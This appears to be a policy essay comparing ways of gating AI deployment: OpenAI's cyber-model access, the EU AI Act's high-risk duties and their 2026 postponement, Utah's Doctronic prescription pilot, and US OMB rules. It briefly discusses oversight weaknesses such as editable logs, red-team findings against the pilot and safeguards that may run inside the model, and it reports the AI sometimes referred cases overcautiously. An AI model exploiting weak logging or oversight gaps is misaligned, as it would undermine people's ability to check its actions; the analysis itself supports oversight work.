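The best public evidence concerns what the models can do. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a website's code, and reported them to Google, which fixed a high-severity flaw as a result. OpenAI also reports more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system. SpecterOps, a security firm in the partner programme, says the model finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. But OpenAI chose these examples, and its own researchers made the V8 discovery,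 so that discovery doesn't test whether the programme gives access to the right outsiders.

The specialist model isn't always the better tool. The Next Web pointed out that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. On a hard test of building exploits, Sol with Blue access did better under the standard step limit. Some companies may be applying for Red when Blue would serve them just as well.

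A fair test of the gate would compare defenders who got access with similar ones who didn't, and count the flaws they repaired as well as those they found. It would also follow the applicants OpenAI rejected. In February, the company expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon. The gate mainly delays honest applicants if rejected attackers switch to those models, but it gives defenders time to repair their systems if the alternatives are much weaker. No public study seems to have measured which of these is happening.

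## Conditions on high-risk use in law: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets conditions by law, whereas OpenAI wrote its own conditions for access to its cybersecurity models and can change them at will. Most of the Act's conditions depend on what an AI system is for. A public office faces few requirements when it uses a language model to summarise its meetings. If it uses the same model to assess benefit claims, the Act classes the system as high-risk, and both the supplier and the office take on many duties.

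Most of those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but days before that deadline the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later.

### One model in four jobs

Under the Act, a "provider" is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

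A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in a list called Annex III. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and several kinds of police work. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. One model in the benefits office could therefore fall under four different sets of rules:

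| Job | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Summarising staff meetings | None specific to this use |
| Answering tenants' questions in a chat window | Tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Sorting incoming claims by type | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document why and register the system |
| Assessing claims or suspending payments | All the high-risk duties |

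The exemption in the third row never covers profiling, which includes using software to evaluate someone's finances. A system that compares a tenant's declared income with tax data would therefore almost certainly be high-risk, even if it only made a recommendation.

Many cases are less clear. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were due by February 2026 but were still in draft that July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

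### Buying the system

Imagine that the benefits office is in an EU city and buys a newly developed claims system in January 2028. The software company that sells it is the provider and the office is the deployer. Their main duties are:

| Subject | Software company | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
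| Oversight (14 and 26) | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Fundamental rights (27) | Supply information about the system's risks | Assess the effect on people's rights before first use |
| Registration (49) | Register itself and the system in an EU database | Register itself and its use of the system |

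The company also has to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. It then assesses whether its own product complies. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, so no authority tests the claims system before the office buys it.

Under Article 26 of the amended Act, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the supplier. This is the closest the Act comes to a gate for the claims system. But the office carries out the check itself, and a database entry shows only that the supplier has vouched for its product.

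Before first use, the office also has to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 lists six items for this assessment:

- how the office will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect
- what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

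The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. It can rely on an assessment someone else made for a similar case, which saves work but could miss a local problem. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that Article 27 sets a minimum and that member states may examine their public bodies' plans more strictly. The Act's rules for providers leave states much less freedom. If Gill-Pedro is right, a country could require its benefits offices to get approval before using an AI system, without a change in EU law.

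### A contested decision

In March, the system wrongly reports that a tenant has undeclared income and recommends suspending the rent support. Mara, who oversees the system, approves the suspension. The tenant discovers it in May, after losing the flat.

The office should already have told the tenant that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make such decisions. Article 86 entitles the tenant to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The tenant can also complain to the market surveillance authority. An equality body that suspects discrimination can ask that authority for documents, and the authority must obtain them from the company or the office if necessary.

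None of this restores the payments, so the tenant has to appeal under national law, which determines whether the suspension was lawful. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, but the office would reply that Mara made this decision. The tenant would then have to argue that Mara's approval was a formality.

Logs kept for six months from March should still exist when the tenant complains in May. But a court might not hear the case until the following year, when the logs may be important evidence. The office may have deleted them by then, unless national law requires it to keep them longer. A careful office would preserve the relevant logs as soon as a complaint arrived.

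The six-month duty also covers only logs that the company or the office controls. If the system sends its requests to a model run by another company, that company may hold the most informative records. The provider and its suppliers must have a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs, and they would be wise to include logs in it.

If the office discovers that the system is putting people's rights at risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the company and the authority. Breaches of the main high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so in some countries the office may face no fine even if the company faces a large one.

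### When a deployer becomes a provider

It would probably be a mistake for the office to use its general office assistant to assess claims instead of buying a specialised system, because Article 25 makes a deployer the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

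The benefits office would then have to produce the technical documentation, run the quality management system, assess the assistant's compliance and register it. It would need to know a good deal about a model it didn't build, so the original company generally has to help. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that company to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing, and the company can now be fined if it refuses.

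The company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier of general office software has a strong incentive to include that prohibition in its terms. An office that ignores the prohibition takes on all the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

### Two people for a face match

One person is enough to oversee the claims system, but Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The system's log must identify those people and record the times of use, the database searched and the image that produced the match.

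This rule is stricter than the one for benefits, but its exceptions are wide. The two-person check doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and the authorities doing that work are likely to be the main users.

Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect need outside authorisation for each use, which the benefits office does not. They must get it beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect on the basis of objective facts.

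### The dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start.

| Systems | Old date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
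| Safety parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already on the market when the duties start | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters most to an office that already has a claims system. If the design doesn't change significantly, the office and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply. The amendment applies this grace period to a whole type and model, including copies sold later. A company that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after December without meeting the new requirements. After August 2030, this exception no longer covers systems for public authorities.

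The rule could discourage improvements. A significant design change ends the grace period, so a supplier might postpone a better income check to avoid a full assessment.

The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to register these systems is in the fifth section and has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed first section, so probably few systems have to be registered before December 2027.

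### Missing standards for logging

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that a company that does so has met the corresponding duties. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard, on quality management, had just appeared and that the rest were still in development.

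Two of the drafts, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970, cover logging, and the first also covers transparency and human oversight. Until a harmonised standard is ready, a company has to work from the wording of Article 12, which requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must be detailed enough to help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works in use. The article lists specific events to record only for remote biometric identification.

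A log could arguably satisfy this wording without recording what happened between Mara and the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for work that people and AI do together. Failures often come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. In the tenant's case, a court would want to know what Mara saw on the screen, how long she looked at it and whether she opened the tax record.

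### No signatures and no identity for each agent

Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or an outside copy of the log, so an ordinary database table that the office's administrators can edit could satisfy it. Another article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work, which gives some reason to protect logs from intruders but not from the office itself.

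The Act relies instead on penalties: a company or office can be fined for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. This deters falsification only if somebody can detect it, which is difficult with an editable log. Standards could later call for tamper-evident logs, but companies would be free to comply with the Act in another way.

The Act also does not require an identifier for each agent. The EU database records the product, the company and, for public bodies, the user. These entries correspond roughly to the system code in the proposal for AI IDs, but the database has no equivalent of the instance code. The logs might have to distinguish between running copies to make the system traceable, but the Act leaves that to the provider's judgment.

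Otsuka and colleagues criticise the Act for not assigning responsibility when an agent does more than it was authorised to do. They are right about compensation. The office keeps its duties as deployer whatever its agent does, and the authority can enforce them, but enforcement doesn't compensate the tenant. The EU's new rules on defective products, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover death, injury and damage to property or data, so they probably wouldn't cover lost rent support.

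### Agents whose purpose is open-ended

The Act works best for a product with one stated purpose, and an agent that can read files, write letters and use any software in the office does not have one. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. A system can also move into a higher risk class when someone applies it to a new task.

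For example, Mara might ask the general office agent to "deal with case 318", and the agent might check the tenant's income, decide that the claim fails and suspend the payment. The supplier never intended this use and the office's managers never approved it. It is unclear whether one employee's request changes the system's purpose and makes the office a provider. If the office regularly allowed such requests, it would be hard to deny that it had changed the purpose and become a provider.

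The office can lower this risk by denying the general agent permission to read tax data or suspend payments. The agent's permissions would also be useful evidence of the purpose the office actually intended. The Act doesn't require these restrictions, but they are more reliable than a rule in the staff handbook.

Updates are another difficulty. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Accountability-Gated Deployment is stricter, since any change to the configuration cancels an agent's credential. Correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't require a new assessment under the Act. But a new version of the underlying model might behave differently in thousands of cases, and the provider has to judge whether it planned for that.

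### Whether overseers catch errors

The oversight duty protects the tenant only if Mara notices when the system is wrong. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that she can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Experiments suggest that this is a lot to expect.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists classified this share of the scans correctly:

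| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. Both studies are small, and a wrong diagnosis is a different kind of error from a wrong income figure.

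Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment for the Commission's research centre, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. In it, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system that discriminated and others one designed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

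Not every study finds that people trust machines too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The second also found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't reproduce that pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The publicity may have made officials more careful, though nobody knows how long such an effect lasts.

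A simple calculation shows why the rate matters. If N is the number of claims, e the share the system gets wrong and c the share of those errors that overseers catch, then

wrong decisions = N × e × (1 − c)

If an office decides 1,000 claims with a 5% error rate and its overseers catch 40% of the errors, 30 people get a wrong decision. The Act doesn't set a minimum for this catch rate or require the office to measure it.

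An inspector can easily check that the system has a stop button and that Mara attended a course, but it is much harder to check whether she would press the button at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests don't easily show whether oversight under Article 14 is effective. The office could test this directly by adding a few invented claims with known errors to Mara's queue each month and counting how many she catches. It would need to tell staff and make sure that no invented claim led to a payment. If Mara missed most of the errors, the office would need fewer cases per caseworker, a second reviewer or a better system.

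### The argument over postponement

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the high-risk duties for two years. They complained that the EU's rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The Commission then found through its consultations that standards, guidance, national authorities and assessment bodies were all late. In the amending regulation, the EU gives these delays as the reason for the new dates and acknowledges that the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

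The cost of compliance is uncertain. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Organisations using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. But a supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A start-up with a single claims system can't spread that cost over many products as a large supplier can. The 2026 amendment lets small companies meet some of the documentation and quality management rules in a simplified way.

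Opponents of the delay were concerned about the people the systems assess. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the Commission's wider package, which also included changes to data protection law, "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

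The opponents had some success. The Commission wanted to drop registration for systems that providers consider exempt, such as the one that sorts claims by type, but the final law kept it with a shorter form. The Commission had also proposed tying the starting dates to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies and offices plan, and they make another quiet delay harder.

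Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU's amendments to the AI Act more cosmetic than real, because the EU gained time but kept what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

The companies had a good case on standards, since a supplier can't easily design a compliant log before anyone has settled what it should contain. The case is weaker for the deployer's duties. The benefits office needs no technical standard to train Mara, tell tenants that it uses AI or think through what happens if the system is wrong. Lawmakers could have kept those duties on the original date for systems already in use. As things stand, a tenant whose payments stop in 2027 has to rely on data protection law and national appeals. If the remaining standards are late again, suppliers will have the same reason to ask for another postponement before December 2027.

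## Admitting an AI system to one medical task in stages: Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying out an AI system from one company, Doctronic, on a single medical task, renewing prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the supplier of a benefits system can usually assess its own product and sell it without a public trial.

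A 2024 state law makes this possible by letting Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) set aside particular rules for a company for a limited time. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must act with the agency that regulates the field, which here is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Fortune reported that the service began in December. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

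### Which medicines the AI can renew

The agreement lists 192 medicines, a number most reports round to 190. Many are common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression or birth control. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

The list leaves out controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin even though the memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant for people who take it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes pain management drugs,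 but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose Ruth, who lives in rural Utah, is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Under the agreement, her request goes like this:

1. Ruth opens a free account. She learns that she is dealing with AI, how Doctronic will use her data and how to complain to the state.
2. An outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, verifies her identity to the second level of NIST's scale for identity checks.
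3. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and compares the name with her verified identity. If it can't match them, it turns her away and gives her an address for technical support.
4. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
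5. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If the case is complex, or the information conflicts or raises a safety concern, a doctor licensed in Utah decides.
7. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

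Ruth can also ask for a doctor at any point. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports a $4 fee, with a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear the request. She must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, but the agreement doesn't specify how many.

### From 250 patients to monthly samples

Doctors' checks become lighter in three stages:

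| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the agreement, the first stage covers 250 patients in all, and a summary of Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, gives the same figure. Several news reports differ. Becker's Hospital Review and IT Brief UK both wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes in the agreement's list.

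Accounts of the second stage differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says Doctronic will check 10% of cases in that stage, while the agreement requires a review of every decision. The AI office's director can amend the protocol in writing, which might explain the difference, but the state doesn't appear to have published an amendment.

The agreement also names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, without setting the score needed to move to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that the system must first demonstrate "consistent safety". In practice, the AI office therefore decides when doctors stop checking renewals in advance.

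### What Doctronic records and reports

Doctronic has to log every decision point in the AI system and make the log available for review. Each month it tells the AI office how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of these a doctor reviewed and how often the doctor agreed. It also sends complaints and a random selection of cases with the patients' details removed. It must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

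The agreement calls for checks on the integrity of software and information, but not for signed log entries or a copy of the log outside the company. The state therefore depends on Doctronic for most of its information about the pilot. Ruth may have even less information if something goes wrong, because the state exempted the AI from the duty to create medical records and give patients access to them.

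### The rules the state set aside

Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to approve prescription renewals. During the agreement, the licensing division won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The state also relaxed some rules on remote medical care.

A further exemption covers clinicians who work for Doctronic. A prescription must name a prescriber, and the division won't discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be named on it. In the third stage, Ruth's pill bottle could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw her request.

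Privacy law still applies, and Utah can't waive federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and the agency's position could change.

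### Liability and insurance

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the state that arise from its work. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it.

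Doctronic's terms of service made a claim against the company harder. In May 2026 the AI office found that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, Ruth would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Later slides for the medical board, titled *Healthcare AI* and published by the State of Utah, list updated terms "to clarify liability" but don't give the new wording.

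The agreement doesn't require insurance, but Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI and holds it to the same standard as a doctor. When asked about harm to patients, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk".

Malpractice insurance generally pays when the insured party owes damages. It makes a start-up more likely to be able to pay a large claim, but it doesn't establish that the start-up was at fault. If a court had upheld the $200 cap, the insurer would have paid Ruth only $200, however large the policy. Doctronic doesn't appear to have published the policy's limit or exclusions, so patients can't tell how much protection it offers.

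### Results after five months

About three months in, the state reported that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet (the update is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). In May it published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare give percentages but no case counts. Out of every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

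| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only a second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information. Nobody rechecked the approvals for anything the first doctor had missed.

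Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals and judged each one on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. However, a disagreement between the doctors and the AI doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was dangerous. In the state's earlier update, Doctronic had rated the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. But Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

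### What 250 clean reviews can show

A trial of this size is good for finding common errors. If the AI misread one label in 20, there would be about 12 such mistakes in 250 reviews, and doctors would almost certainly notice some of them.

Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose doctors review 250 cases and find nothing wrong. If the AI errs in a share p of cases, independently of one another, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is therefore

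(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

After 250 clean reviews, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system handling 100,000 renewals a year would get about 1,200 wrong. The upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean reviews, so if all 1,250 reviews in the first two stages were clean, it would fall to about 0.24%.

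| True error rate | Chance that 250 cases contain no error | Chance that 1,250 cases contain no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

The upper limit on the error rate is higher for any single class of medicines. If only ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, the error rate for that class could be as high as 26% even if all ten reviews found no errors. Reviewing 250 cases in each class without finding an error would lower the limit to 1.2%, so it matters which version of the first stage is correct.

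The calculation also assumes that doctors catch every error, which is hard to believe given the experiments on human oversight. If they caught half, the limit for 250 reviews would double to about 2.4%.

Monthly samples do little to close the gap. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month in the third stage and makes one serious error a month. A 5% sample has a one-in-20 chance of including that case, so a reviewer would take 20 months on average to see one. Complaints and hospital records would probably reveal the problem sooner, if someone connected them to the renewal.

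Each review applies to the system as it was at the time. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing how often it was overcautious. The agreement doesn't specify a version of the AI or require new reviews after an update. Under Accountability-Gated Deployment, such a change would void the system's approval.

### Objections from doctors, and the state's replies

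On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every renewal needs a new review of doses, side effects and interactions. They warned that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

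The state refused the next day, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The board only advises the licensing division, so it couldn't stop the pilot. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The reply dealt with the first stage, but many objections concern the later ones. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to work on its own. The college wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension and asked for records of what information the AI relied on, what it recommended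 and how a clinician responded.

Critics also object that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, as a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). Surescripts would show the AI that Ruth collected her pills, but not her latest kidney test or a hospital doctor's advice to stop taking them.

In its May memorandum, the AI office replied that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. Busy practices approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The office also cited an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed, and a figure showing that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without the AI, people who have no provider may be unable to get their medicine.

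The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face, and missing information matters most in long-term treatment. It still decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record. It recommended that Doctronic ask for the record or offer a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both.

The office proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would refer the case to a doctor if the patient answered "yes" to any question. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state's later slides record the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide, since Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs. Experts had reviewed the list before launch, but flecainide came under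 scrutiny only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns.

An outside security team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the state's three-month update. The AI office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that "hard stops" prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. But the office didn't say whether these stops run outside the model, and its point about typical users doesn't cover people who try to deceive the system.

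### Extension and new pilots

Seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in its first stage. The agreement's 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026, with one extension of up to a year allowed. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, but the state doesn't appear to have announced an extension. If the agreement ended on time, Doctronic's protection from enforcement ended with it, and its final report was due in late November.

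In October, Utah added three more medical AI pilots, for acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026), they could eventually run without human review. The state also brought in outside evaluators, which partly meets the doctors' demand for independent evidence.

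Nolla Health's acne pilot also has three stages, but it lets AI issue first prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement forbids. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep" and now sits on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare. Doctronic's results are weak evidence that AI can handle first prescriptions, because a doctor had already diagnosed each of its patients and chosen the drug.

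## Permission before governments use AI in sensitive functions: US rules and the proposal for congressional approval

In Utah, a state office decides when Doctronic's system may work with fewer checks. A US federal agency that wants to use an AI system usually decides for itself whether the system is ready. A proposal from May 2026 would give that decision to Congress for the functions a president could most easily abuse.

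The current rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The OMB is the White House office that supervises how agencies spend money and run their programmes. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster as well as to control it.

### High-impact uses

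The strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers and deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its housing agent would therefore probably be high-impact. Having Mara approve every suspension would not change this, because the definition applies with or without human oversight.

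An agency can decide that a use on the list isn't high-impact. An official explains why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency publishes a summary. The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The benefits office could say that its system only flags cases and that caseworkers decide, even if caseworkers nearly always follow the flags.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt a set of minimum practices for high-impact systems, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside reconstruction of OMB's 2025 list, counts 445 high-impact systems among 3,611. The last column shows how many of the 445 had each practice in place, according to the agencies themselves:

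| Practice | What the agency must do | Systems with it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before use, with realistic outcomes in mind | 45 |
| Impact assessment | Describe the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; an official signs to accept the risk | 37 |
| Independent review | Have someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system check the assessment | 37 |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes after deployment | 40 |
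| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output | 45 |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | 37 |
| Appeals | Offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | 16 |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | 47 |

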